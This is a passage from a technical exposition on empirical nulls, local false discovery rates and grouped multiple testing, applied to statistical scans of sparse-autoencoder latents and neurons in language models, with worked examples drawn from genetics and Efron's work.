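A researcher can also ask how much the choice of null matters in a particular scan. Roquain and Verzelen's method for this needs independent scores and an upper limit on the share of informative features, say 10%:

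1. Take a candidate null, multiply it by 0.9, and subtract it from the observed distribution of scores.
2. Check whether the remainder could be the distribution of the other 10%, allowing for sampling error. If it would have to contain negative counts, reject the candidate.
3. Repeat this for a grid of values of θ and σ. The candidates that survive form a confidence region for the true null.
4. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg with every null in the region, and keep only the features that all of them select.

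They tried this on 10,000 simulated scores, 10% of them informative. When the informative scores followed N(3,1), every null in the region gave at least 532 discoveries. In an unfavourable case like the one above, the region contained both N(0,1), which gave discoveries, and N(0, 1.26²), which gave none, so the safe choice is to report nothing. On a leukaemia dataset of 3,051 genes, no null in the region gave any discoveries, while the HIV gene data still supported some discoveries.

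The limit of 1.26 is much larger than Efron's limit of 1.04 for the same 10% share. Efron's limit is the greatest width the peak can appear to have when the null is N(0,1) and every score has normal noise. The 1.26 limit is the greatest true width the null can have while the peak still looks like N(0,1), if informative scores can follow any distribution.

### When informative features can only score high

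The null distribution is easier to estimate if informative features never score lower than null ones. The lower tail then comes mostly from null features, so we can estimate the null distribution from its shape. *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pollution sensors across a city, where local sources can raise a sensor's reading above the background level but cannot lower it.

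Suppose the null is N(0,1) and 30% of features are informative, all scoring far to the right. The median score is then 0.57, compared with 0 under the null. The 1st percentile is −2.19, close to the −2.33 expected without informative features. Carpentier and colleagues estimate θ and σ from such low quantiles and correct for the remaining bias.

In this setting the null is identifiable even when more than half of the features are informative. Carpentier and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg with their fitted null controls the FDR asymptotically when up to 90% of features are informative. Their bound on the excess FDR is a constant times log(n)/n^(1/16), where n is the number of features. Without the constant, this is 5.3 for 16,384 features and falls below 1 only when n is around 10²⁹, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a scan of realistic size.

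Most scans that compare two classes of prompts are not one-sided either. A latent can be informative because it fires less when the behaviour occurs, and Tahimic and Cheng searched for latents in both directions. The assumption is more plausible when a scan compares one narrow topic with a wide range of ordinary text, because no single kind of latent is much more active in the comparison text. If some informative latents score low, they will usually make the estimated null too wide, so the scan will miss some informative latents but will not report more false ones.

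### How many features are linked to a behaviour?

Interpretability papers often report how many features they selected, but this number can be very different from the number of informative features. In the prostate study, about 420 genes were probably informative, but the cutoff selected only 51 because the average fdr of an informative gene was 0.68. Efron expected a repeat of the study to produce a list that barely overlapped with the first.

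An estimate of p₀ has to count the informative features that nobody can pick out. A common estimator, due to John Storey, uses the large p-values. Null features have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction 1 − λ of them should exceed any threshold λ. The estimate is

p₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ) / [n(1 − λ)]

*Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024) shows that this estimate of p₀ tends to be too high because some informative features also have p-values above λ, and the formula counts them as null. The p-values must also come from the right null. When the null is wider than N(0,1), p-values based on N(0,1) can make the estimate too low, as they did in the constructed scan.

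For narrow behaviours, very few features are selected. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They used a penalty that pushes most of the probe's coefficients to exactly zero. In six models, the probe kept between 1 and 35 neurons per 100,000.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with stricter labels and found that such counts understate how many neurons carry the information. Its probes kept two to nine of the 348,160 neurons in each of two models. In one model, Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons checked across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had dropped. This is a known effect of the penalty, which tends to keep one member of a correlated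 group and drop the others. With a penalty that spreads weight across the group, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed at the top of the ranking.

A scan scores each neuron separately, so it would probably count many of the dropped neurons as informative. But if each of the nine selected neurons stood for a hundred others, the total would be only 0.3% of the model's neurons. That is well within Efron's limit, although this estimate leaves out neurons with weaker links of their own.

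Experiments that intervene on neurons also show that some narrow behaviours depend on limited sets of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a model's prediction. Of the groups that passed its tests on at least ten new prompts, 42.3% were involved in completing common phrases such as "make up". A scan could still find many other neurons that merely correlate with these behaviours.

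Broader behaviours involve more features. Cavus and colleagues cite a study in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counts language-specific neurons, but its counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama-3.1, it lists 269 neurons for French at a 1% threshold and 1,786 at 5%. For Tibetan, it lists 1,492 and 5,687. The differences between languages may be informative, but none of these numbers is an estimate of p₀.

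The most extreme example comes from a medical model rather than a language model. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests 479 latents for an association with mortality among hospital patients. For 385 of them (80%), the 95% confidence interval excluded the value for no association. Of these, 223 were associated with higher mortality and 162 with lower.

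Storey's formula gives a rough estimate of p₀ from this count. About 95% of null latents should have intervals that include the no-link value, and 94 latents did, so the estimated number of null latents is 94/0.95, or about 99. If the intervals are accurate, p₀ is about 0.21. This low value is plausible because severe illness affects many measurements at once. An empirical null fitted to these scores would mostly describe informative latents.

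None of these studies provides a p₀ for an ordinary scan of language-model features. On this evidence, Efron's limit is plausible for narrow behaviours but doubtful for broad ones such as sentiment, language or general safety.

### Filtering the candidates first

The clinical study tested only latents that fired more than 1% of the time. Filters like this are common and can greatly lower p₀. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and then selected 129 for sentiment, which is 25% of the filtered set but 0.4% of the dictionary.

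Here is a constructed example with 32,768 latents, 600 of them informative. The last column uses Efron's table.

| Latents kept | Number | Informative | Share | Largest σ₀ under N(0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,768 | 600 | 1.8% | below 1.02 |
| Most active | 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 1.04 |
| Highest scorers on separate prompts | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 1.22 |

If the fitted σ₀ is 1.22 when the true null is N(0,1), a score of 4 shrinks to 3.28, and its one-sided p-value becomes about 16 times larger. Real discoveries could disappear from the shortlist. The worst case is unlikely for latents chosen by their scores, because most informative ones will have effects well above 1.5. It is more likely when latents are filtered by activity, which keeps active latents regardless of effect size.

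Filtering by score on the same prompts is worse. If the 2,000 latents with the largest scores in either direction included all 600 informative ones, they would all have z-values beyond about ±2. The histogram would be empty around zero, leaving no central peak to fit.

A researcher can prevent most of this by dropping latents that fire too rarely to test, fitting the null to all the others, and only then narrowing the list by activity or relevance. This works if the null scores of the latents left on the list spread as widely as those used in the fit. If only the filtered scores are available, the researcher can still use Efron's table to see how much the informative features could have widened the centre.

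## When most features are weakly related to the behaviour

Efron's 10% limit makes sense only if most features are null. A language model may have few strictly null features. Prompts that show a behaviour nearly always differ slightly in vocabulary and subject from prompts that do not, and most latents respond to something in the text. A large enough sample would therefore show a small difference for almost every latent. Nearly all features would then be informative, far more than the n/log n boundary. An empirical null can still be useful in such a scan, but a discovery then means that a feature's difference is unusual compared with those of most other features.

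### A model without a null group

Efron describes this case with a one-group model. Each feature has a true effect μ, the average z-value it would get over many scans of the same size. The effects follow some distribution g, and each observed z-value is the true effect plus noise:

μ ~ g and z | μ ~ N(μ, 1)

The distribution g may include a group of features at exactly zero, but it does not have to.

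In Efron's example, 90% of the effects come from N(0, 0.5²) and 10% from N(2.5, 0.5²). Most effects are small, but none is exactly zero. Noise blurs the two groups into a single-peaked histogram. Fitting a parabola to the log of the curve at zero gives p₀ = 0.93 and a null of N(0.02, 1.14²).

Efron treats effects of 1.5 or more as interesting. Because g is known in this example, Bayes' rule gives the exact chance that a feature with a given score has an effect below 1.5. At z = 3 that chance is 0.21. The empirical null comes close without using g, giving an fdr of 0.26 at the same score. The theoretical null gives 0.09, so it makes high-scoring features look much more likely to be interesting than they are.

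The width of the fitted null depends on the features that score near zero. If V₀ is the variance of the true effects among features with a z-value of exactly 0, then

σ₀ = 1/√(1 − V₀)

If all of those features had zero effect, V₀ would be 0 and the null would have a standard deviation of 1. Here V₀ is 0.24, so the standard deviation is 1.14.

### From "null" to "uninteresting"

In his 2004 paper, Efron calls features "interesting" or "uninteresting" instead of "significant" or "nonsignificant". To explain why, he fits a one-group model with eight possible effect sizes to the 444 z-values from the HIV drug data. In the fitted model, 60.8% of the drug–mutation pairs have an effect of exactly 0, and 10.6% have large effects, such as −10.9 and 6.1. The other 28.6% have effects of −1.8, −1.1 or 2.4.

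It is unclear how to classify this last group. If its members are interesting, the right null is the theoretical N(0,1), and about 174 of the 444 pairs are interesting, which is too many for a screening study. If they are uninteresting, the null has to include them and becomes approximately N(−0.34, 1.19²), almost the same as the null Efron fitted to the central peak. The choice matters for scores around −3, where the fdr is 0.10 under the theoretical null and 0.61 under the empirical one.

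Efron points out that with far more patients, all the pairs with nonzero effects would eventually differ significantly from zero. A modest effect can be real but uninteresting next to much larger ones. The right null therefore depends partly on which effects are worth following up, and we can't determine that from the scores.

### What the software estimates when nothing is exactly zero

If no effect is exactly zero, an fdr of 0.2 cannot be the chance that a feature's effect is zero. Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh (2024), in *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption*, work out what it is instead. They assume N(0,1) noise and effects that are symmetric around zero, and split the density of the scores into two parts:

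f(z) = φ(z) × E[e^(−μ²/2)] + φ(z) × E[(cosh(μz) − 1) e^(−μ²/2)]

Here φ is the standard normal density, E is an average over the true effects, and cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. Since cosh(0) = 1, the second part is zero at z = 0, so the first part, a normal curve, accounts for all the density there. Under the zero assumption, all the density at zero comes from null features, which gives the same split. Software that relies on this assumption therefore estimates the first part, whether or not any effect is exactly zero.

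Xiang and colleagues call the features in the first part inactive. A feature with a true effect of μ is inactive with probability e^(−μ²/2), which is 1 for an effect of 0, 0.88 for 0.5, 0.61 for 1, and 0.01 for 3. The estimated fdr is the chance that a feature with a given score is inactive, which is higher than the chance that its effect is exactly zero.

A feature is inactive, roughly, if its true effect is too small to account for its score z. When most effects are tiny and a few are large, as in a narrow Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails), "too small" means below about 1.38/|z| in size. An fdr of 0.2 at z = 4 then means a one-in-five chance that the true effect is within about 0.34 of zero.

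Xiang and colleagues tested this on two simulated sets of 10,000 scores. In the first, 80% of the effects were exactly zero and the rest followed a Cauchy distribution. In the second, all the effects followed a narrower Cauchy distribution, so none was zero. They ran three common programs, locfdr, fdrtool and qvalue, on both sets. In the second set, the true chance of a zero effect was 0 at every score, but all three programs gave fdr values far above 0. Their estimates closely followed the chance of an effect being inactive. The formula above gives 94% inactive effects in the first set and 92% in the second, so it makes sense that the programs treated the two sets alike.

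A larger scan would not solve this problem, because after noise is added, effects at exactly zero look just like effects clustered narrowly around zero. Xiang and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the chance that an effect is exactly zero for every symmetric distribution of effects, but that the chance of being inactive is easy to estimate. Stronger assumptions, such as those behind Jin and Cai's Fourier method, can make it possible to estimate the chance of an exact zero. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether an fdr based on an empirical null has a similarly direct interpretation.

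### Why the centre widens with more examples

The effect μ is measured in standard errors, so it grows with the sample. Let rᵢ be the true correlation between latent i and the behaviour, and n the number of independent examples. For small correlations,

zᵢ ≈ √n × rᵢ + noise

If the correlations have mean 0 and standard deviation τ across latents, the variance of the scores is

σ₀² ≈ 1 + nτ²

In the scores' variance, 1 + nτ², the 1 comes from noise and nτ² comes from the real correlations. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, the scores do too, and only the width of the peak shows that it contains anything besides noise.

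The table is for τ = 0.01. Its last two columns give the smallest observed correlation that passes a cutoff of 3.09 standard deviations under each null.

| Examples | σ₀ | Latents beyond ±3.09 | Cutoff, theoretical null | Cutoff, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.3% | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 2.9% | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 100,000 | 3.32 | 35% | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.05 | 76% | 0.003 | 0.031 |

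Given enough examples, a scan that uses the theoretical null selects nearly every latent. If it uses the empirical null instead, the cutoff settles at about 3τ, so a latent has to stand out from the other latents however many examples there are. Efron considers this an advantage. In his example, 99% of effects come from N(0, 0.1²) and 1% equal 5. As the sample grows, tests against the theoretical null eventually reject every case, while tests against the empirical null keep selecting the same 1%.

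As in Efron's covariate model, persistent confounding also widens the centre as the sample grows. If it adds correlations with variance c², then

σ₀² ≈ 1 + n(τ² + c²)

and a single scan reveals only the sum of τ² and c².

Rescoring random subsets of the prompts can help rule out other causes. If weak links or confounding widened the centre, σ₀² − 1 should halve when n is halved. A standard error that is too small by a constant factor would leave σ₀² − 1 the same at every sample size. The test cannot distinguish weak links from confounding, because σ₀² − 1 changes with n in the same way for both.

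Separating real links from confounding requires a second set of prompts in which the behaviour varies but the suspected confounders do not vary with it in the same way. Suppose each scan uses 10,000 examples and has a σ₀ of 1.41. If the extra width comes entirely from real links, each latent has the same true effect in both scans, and the two sets of scores should have a correlation of about 0.5 across latents. If it comes from confounders that are unrelated between the two sets of prompts, the correlation should be near 0.

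### How geneticists met the same problem

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of places where it varies. The two groups may differ in ancestry, and the patients may be distantly related to one another. Either problem can inflate the scores of genetic variants that have nothing to do with the disease.

Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, proposed estimating this inflation from the scan itself. Their method, genomic control, estimates the factor λ (σ₀² in the notation used here) by which the squared z-values are too large, and corrects every variant by it. Even slight relatedness matters in a large study. If the patients' gene copies have a correlation of 0.001 and the controls are unrelated, λ is 2 with 1,000 people in each group and 3 with 2,000. Devlin, Roeder and Wasserman, in *Genomic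 control, a new approach to genetic-based association studies*, show that differences in ancestry can bias a comparison by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows.

Devlin and colleagues estimated λ from variants that were unlikely to affect the disease, but researchers usually computed it from the median or mean score across the whole genome. This treats all the inflation as confounding, which is reasonable if few variants affect the trait. Many traits, however, turned out to be polygenic, meaning that very many variants each have a small effect.

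*Genomic inflation factors under polygenic inheritance* (2011) showed that polygenic traits should substantially inflate test statistics even without confounding, by an amount that depends partly on sample size. The predictions were consistent with studies of height in about 4,000 and 133,000 people. Dividing the test statistics in these studies by the inflation factor λ would remove real signal.

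Geneticists then developed LD score regression to separate the two sources of inflation. LD stands for linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between variants that people tend to inherit together. A variant's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. As *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* explains, a variant with many correlated neighbours is more likely to be correlated with one that affects the trait. Confounding from ancestry should have no relationship with the LD score. The expected squared z-value of a variant with LD score ℓ is therefore

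E[z²] = 1 + na + (nh²/M) × ℓ

where n is the number of people, M is the number of variants, h² is the share of variation in the trait that the variants explain, and a is the contribution of confounding. A regression of z² on ℓ gives a slope that reflects polygenic effects and an intercept that reflects confounding. In a schizophrenia study of about 70,000 people, the average z² was 1.61 and the intercept was 1.07, so confounding explained only about a ninth of the inflation.

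This separation fails if confounding is related to the LD score, so a fresh sample is still valuable. Researchers had used LD score regression as part of their evidence that natural selection had made people in Britain taller. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* revisited that evidence with data from a large British health study and found a weaker signal.

### An LD score for latents?

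A researcher could compute a similar score for each latent by summing its squared correlations with all the others. If many latents have real links to a behaviour, latents with higher scores should show stronger associations with that behaviour on average.

But confounding would probably have the same effect. Genetic variants are correlated mainly because they are close together on a chromosome, which has little to do with the ancestry of the people in a study, whereas latents are correlated because they respond to the same kinds of text. If a latent responds to formality, it will be correlated with other latents that do, and a difference in formality between the prompt sets will also affect it. Confounding would then raise the slope of the regression as well as the intercept, and the researcher would mistake some of it for real links.

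Devlin and colleagues used variants unlikely to affect the disease, which is an easier approach to copy. In a scan for hedging, a researcher could look at latents for units of measurement or programming syntax, which should have no real link to hedging. A wide spread in their scores would suggest that the prompt sets differ in ways other than hedging. This is only a rough check, because latents for tone or formality may be more sensitive to confounding than latents for syntax. A second set of prompts with different confounders would give stronger evidence.

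### Redundant neurons

If a mechanism is spread over many features that are each weakly related to the behaviour, an empirical null could treat their effects as part of the background distribution. This might seem likely, because recent experiments show that several neurons often do the same job.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, out of 86,016 in the same layers, that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, which the paper describes as "redundant voting". Keeping only those six and four others that rank among the most important neurons on more than 20% of all prompts changed the probability by 0.08.

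Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

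Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. A study that removes one neuron at a time could therefore miss most of the neurons involved.

However, redundant neurons can still score highly in a scan, even though the model can do without any one of them. A neuron that makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an" presumably fires more on prompts that end in "an". The other neurons with the same effect presumably do too, so each could score highly. An empirical null would hide them only if there were enough of them to shape the centre of the histogram. Redundancy is therefore weak evidence that a scan's bulk contains a mechanism.

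### Outliers or a distributed mechanism

Thousands of features with slight links to the behaviour would be a more serious problem. As a constructed example, take 5,000 uncorrelated latents whose correlations with the behaviour have a standard deviation of 0.01, plus one latent with a correlation of 0.1. With 10,000 examples, σ₀ is 1.41. The single latent has an expected z-value of about 10, or 7.1 after dividing by σ₀, so it is a clear discovery. But it explains only 1% of the variation in the behaviour (0.1²), while the other 5,000 together explain about half:

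5,000 × 0.01² = 0.5

An analyst who reported only the discovery would miss most of the information in the latents about the behaviour. Using the theoretical null would not help much, because a cutoff of ±3.09 would add about 144 of the weak latents to the shortlist and leave out more than 4,800 others that are equally part of the pattern.

Some evidence suggests that outliers often matter most. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the 0.1% of neurons most selective for a task. Averaged over six models, accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9%. Removing language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains.

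But such sets may not account for most of what a model does. The neuron communities described above, each limited to 128 neurons, explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. The remaining predictions may depend on more neurons, or the search may have missed some small groups.

The empirical null is therefore useful for finding features that stand out, but an empty shortlist is poor evidence that a model's features carry no information about a behaviour. A researcher can check for such information by training a probe on the latents that the scan did not shortlist and testing it on prompts with different confounders. If the probe predicts the behaviour well, those latents contain information that the shortlist does not.

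The width of the centre also gives a rough estimate of how much information there is. For M uncorrelated latents, the share of variation in the behaviour that they explain together is about

M(σ₀² − 1)/n

In the constructed example this is 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5, which is correct. In a real scan, the estimate would also include confounding and anything else that widens the centre, and it would count correlated latents more than once. A high value is therefore best treated as a reason to train the probe.

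### When to estimate effects instead of testing them

Testing suits a scan in which a few features stand apart from the rest. If effects vary continuously with no large group near zero, Efron suggests estimating their sizes. He considers this a reasonable way to analyse the California schools, for example. If the true effects follow N(A, B²), the best estimate of a feature's effect is

A + [B²/(1 + B²)] × (z − A)

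This moves every score towards the average and is the idea behind James–Stein estimation. When a single normal curve fits the whole histogram and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, A equals δ₀ and the factor in brackets equals 1 − 1/σ₀².

With 10,000 examples and τ = 0.01, the factor is one half. A latent with a z-value of 4 has an observed correlation of 0.04 with the behaviour and an estimated true correlation of 0.02. There is a 92% chance that the true correlation is above 0.01. Under the empirical null, the same z-value shrinks to 2.8, which is too low for the shortlist. These results are compatible because the latent is almost certainly correlated with the behaviour, but many other latents are correlated with it nearly as strongly.

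If the effects do not follow a normal distribution, the estimate becomes

E(μ | z) = z + (slope of log f at z)

Lindsey's method already supplies the curve f. Xiang and colleagues point out that the expected effect also equals minus the slope of the log of the fdr (the chance that a feature is inactive), so it is large where the fdr falls steeply. Both formulas assume that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If repeated tokens have made the noise wider, the extra noise will be counted as real effects, so the researcher should fix the standard errors first.

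Estimation is better when the aim is to predict a behaviour from many latents, or to compare how much information different layers contain. Efron says his 10% limit is irrelevant to building prediction models. Correlations are also easier than z-values to compare between scans of different sizes.

A researcher who still needs a shortlist can choose the smallest correlation worth studying and rank latents by the probability that their correlation exceeds it. This makes the definition of "interesting" explicit, and the threshold stays the same as the sample grows. The estimates still include any confounding.

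## Groups of features that need different nulls

An empirical null compares each feature with the features near the centre of the score histogram, which works best if all null features have about the same spread of scores. Some SAE latents fire on most tokens and others only a few times in a million, so the spread of their null scores may differ greatly. A single fitted null can then be too narrow for one group and too wide for another.

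### How often latents fire

Firing rates vary over several powers of ten. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that their logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), which compared three types of SAE with 32 active latents per token, the median latent fired on 0.24%, 0.43% or 1.10% of tokens, depending on the type.

Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires over a large number of tokens, but that number varies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) used a million tokens and found no dead latents among 4,096. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, aimed to have about 10% of latents silent over 100,000 tokens and fewer than 2% firing on more than a tenth of tokens. Its SAEs allow 50 active latents per token, so the average firing rate in a dictionary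 of 32,768 is 0.15%.

These figures give a rough idea of group sizes. The table is a constructed example for one such dictionary and 10,000 prompts, with each latent recorded at one token per prompt. It assumes that log firing rates are normally distributed, that the average firing rate is 0.15%, and that 10% of latents never fire over 100,000 tokens.

| Expected firings in 10,000 prompts | Latents | Share |
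|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 23,500 | 72% |
| 5 to 20 | 5,600 | 17% |
| 20 to 100 | 2,900 | 9% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 800 | 2% |
| More than 1,000 | 40 | 0.1% |

Nearly nine in ten latents would fire fewer than 20 times. Carlson records whether a latent fires anywhere in a prompt, which raises the counts. A latent that fires at random on 0.01% of tokens will fire in about 1% of 100-token prompts.

### What rare firing does to a z-value

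Suppose a latent fires on 5 of 10,000 prompts, always with the same strength, and half of the prompts show the behaviour. If k of the five firings are on prompts with the behaviour, then

z ≈ (2k − 5)/√5

Only six scores are possible: ±0.45, ±1.34 and ±2.24. For a null latent, these pairs have probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. The standard deviation is still 1, so these latents do not narrow the histogram overall. But even a latent that fires only when the behaviour occurs cannot score above 2.24.

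When the classes are balanced, a latent that fires n times can score at most about √n, so it needs 16 firings to reach 4 and 22 to reach the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.67. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which predicts latents' activations from other representations of a text, drops latents with fewer than 10 activations in its test set. In a scan, that rule would keep a latent with 10 firings, which can score at most about 3.2.

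Rare latents can narrow the fitted centre in three other ways:

- A dead latent has a difference of 0 and a standard error of 0, so its z-value is undefined. Suppose an analyst records it as 0. If 10% of the scores are zeros of this kind and the rest follow N(0,1), the truncated likelihood with x₀ = 2 gives a σ₀ of 0.91. It then predicts fewer than a fifth of the null latents that really score beyond ±4.
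- An exact test computes the p-value from the possible splits of the firings between the classes. A two-sided exact test gives a 3–2 split a p-value of 1, which becomes a z-value of 0. For null latents with five firings, the resulting z-values have a standard deviation of only 0.68.
- A Mann–Whitney test without the correction for ties makes the scores too small by a factor of about √(1 − (1 − p)³), where p is the firing rate. Null scores then have a standard deviation of 0.94 for latents that fire on half of the prompts, 0.17 for those that fire on 1%, and 0.04 for those that fire on 0.05%.

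If the classes are unbalanced, rare latents can also score very high by chance. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 prompts show the behaviour, and the z-value uses a standard error pooled over both classes. A null latent with five firings has a 77% chance of never firing on those 500 prompts, which gives a score of −0.51. It has a 2.1% chance of firing on two of them, for a score of 3.6, and a 0.1% chance of firing on three, for a score of 5.6. Among 5,000 such latents, about 107 would score 3.6 and about six would score 5.6, whereas under N(0,1) only one would score above 3.5. The many latents that score slightly below zero would also narrow the fitted null, making these chance hits look more convincing.

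Before fitting the null, an analyst should therefore filter latents by their expected number of firings in the smaller class. In this example, a latent needs 100 firings overall to have an expected five among that class's 500 prompts.

Discoveries among the rarest latents may also be hard to reproduce. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The latents that fired least often in one SAE generally had no close counterpart in any of the others.

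### Why frequent latents can have wider nulls

Small differences between the prompt sets affect the scores of frequent latents more. Suppose differences in length or topic make a latent fire at a rate of p(1 + d) in one class and p(1 − d) in the other. If it fires n times in total and p is small, its expected z-value is about d√n. If d varies across latents with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the null scores have a standard deviation of

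√(1 + 0.01n)

This is 1.02 for latents that fire 5 times, 1.4 for those that fire 100 times and 2.2 for those that fire 400 times. The same flaw in the prompts therefore has almost no effect among rare latents but a large one among frequent latents.

The kind of latent also matters. A single-word latent's score depends on how often that word appears in each class, while a more abstract latent may respond to a difference in topic or tone. The two kinds also fire at different rates. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of single-token latents corresponded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% of latents that respond to several unrelated things.

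In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma-2-2B. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10. Some latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and seem to track the current topic. Some near the output promote words that begin with a particular letter. A difference in topic between the prompt sets could therefore widen the null more in the middle layers than elsewhere.

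Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that represent opposite directions in the model's activations. If one member of a pair scores high, the other will probably score low, so an analyst should not count them as two independent discoveries.

### One central fit to two widths

A constructed scan has 16,384 latents, all null. Half have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and half have scores with a standard deviation of 2, the value the formula above gives for latents that fire 300 times.

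Central matching estimates σ₀ from the curvature of the log density at zero. For a mixture of normal groups centred at zero, with shares w and standard deviations σ, the result is

σ₀² = Σ(w/σ) / Σ(w/σ³) = (0.5 + 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.0625) = 1.33

so σ₀ is 1.15. As in the earlier example with fewer wide latents, the wide group has little influence on the centre.

Under a null of N(0, 1.15²), 0.05% of null latents would score beyond ±4, or about 9 in this scan. The true share is 2.3%, or about 373 latents, 43 times as many. All but about one come from the wide group. Central matching also estimates p₀ as 0.87, so 13% of the latents appear informative when none are. The truncated likelihood with x₀ = 2 gives a σ₀ of 1.25 but still underestimates the tail share by a factor of about 17.

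The fitted null is too wide for the narrow group, so a score of 4 shrinks to 3.46 and its p-value becomes about eight times too large. Using one null for both groups therefore adds false discoveries among the frequent latents and could hide real discoveries among the rarer ones.

### Fitting a null to each group

Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, recommends separate analyses when groups differ in this way. For a feature scan, the steps would be:

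1. Divide the latents by something other than their scores, such as layer or overall firing count.
2. Estimate δ₀, σ₀, p₀ and the density of all the scores separately in each group.
3. Compute fdr, or apply Benjamini–Hochberg, within each group.

Splitting does not inflate the overall error rate the way it would with Bonferroni. If at most 10% of each group's discoveries are false, at most 10% of the combined list is false. Efron shows that this also holds approximately for expected rates, as long as the groups yield enough discoveries.

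His main example compares brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without, at 15,443 locations. With N(0,1) as the null and a target of 10%, a combined analysis found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses found 281 in the front half and none in the back. The fitted nulls differed mainly in their centres, which were 0.06 in the front and −0.29 in the back.

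The combined and separate results are related by a simple formula. For features in group A,

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × (share of null features at z that are in A) / (share of all features at z that are in A)

Suppose we add some informative latents to the two-width example, so that the correct combined fdr at z = 4 is 0.8, and the narrow group contains 20% of all latents with that score but only 0.5% of the null ones. The fdr at z = 4 is then 0.8 × 0.005/0.2 = 0.02 for a latent in the narrow group and 0.8 × 0.995/0.8 = 0.995 for one in the wide group.

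The formula is especially useful for small groups. Efron considers a fully separate analysis too demanding for groups of fewer than a few hundred features, and reasonably accurate estimates may need more than 1,000. For a smaller group, he assumes that its null is the same as that of the other features and uses logistic regression to estimate the group's share of all features at each score. In a simulation with 5,000 scores, 50 of them in the group, the error in log fdr at z = 2.5 was 1.6 times that of the combined analysis, rather than the ten times expected from group size alone.

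This shortcut assumes the null widths are equal, so it cannot correct for unequal ones. An analyst can check the assumption by plotting the group's share of features against z near zero, where nearly all features should be null. If the nulls are the same, the share should be flat. In the two-width example, the wide group accounts for 33% of latents at z = 0, 42% at ±1 and 69% at ±2, so the difference in widths would be obvious without looking at the tails.

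### Ranking latents across groups

Once each group has its own null, the analyst must still decide how many discoveries to take from each. Applying a 10% target to every group separately is valid but usually inefficient. In *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, Cai and Sun propose computing each feature's fdr from its own group's null, null proportion and score density, then applying Cai's average-fdr rule to all the groups together. The analyst adds features to the shortlist in order of fdr, lowest first, and stops before their average fdr would exceed the target.

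This applies the same fdr cutoff everywhere, so the weakest discovery in each group is about equally likely to be false. If each group had its own 10% FDR target instead, we might accept a feature with an fdr of 0.4 in one group while rejecting one with an fdr of 0.2 in another. Cai and Sun prove that when the true distributions are known, a common fdr cutoff misses the fewest informative features for a given overall FDR. Their procedure, which estimates the distributions from the data, approaches this result as the groups grow.

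They applied it to a larger version of the California school data, grouping 7,867 schools by the number of test scores reported. The table shows the number of unusual schools found at an FDR of 10%.

| Schools | Number | Fitted σ₀ | One pooled null | Separate targets | Ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 516 | 1.27 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 6,514 | 1.54 | 230 | 173 | 195 |
| Large | 837 | 3.16 | 249 | 85 | 72 |
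| All | 7,867 | 1.59 | 486 | 273 | 282 |

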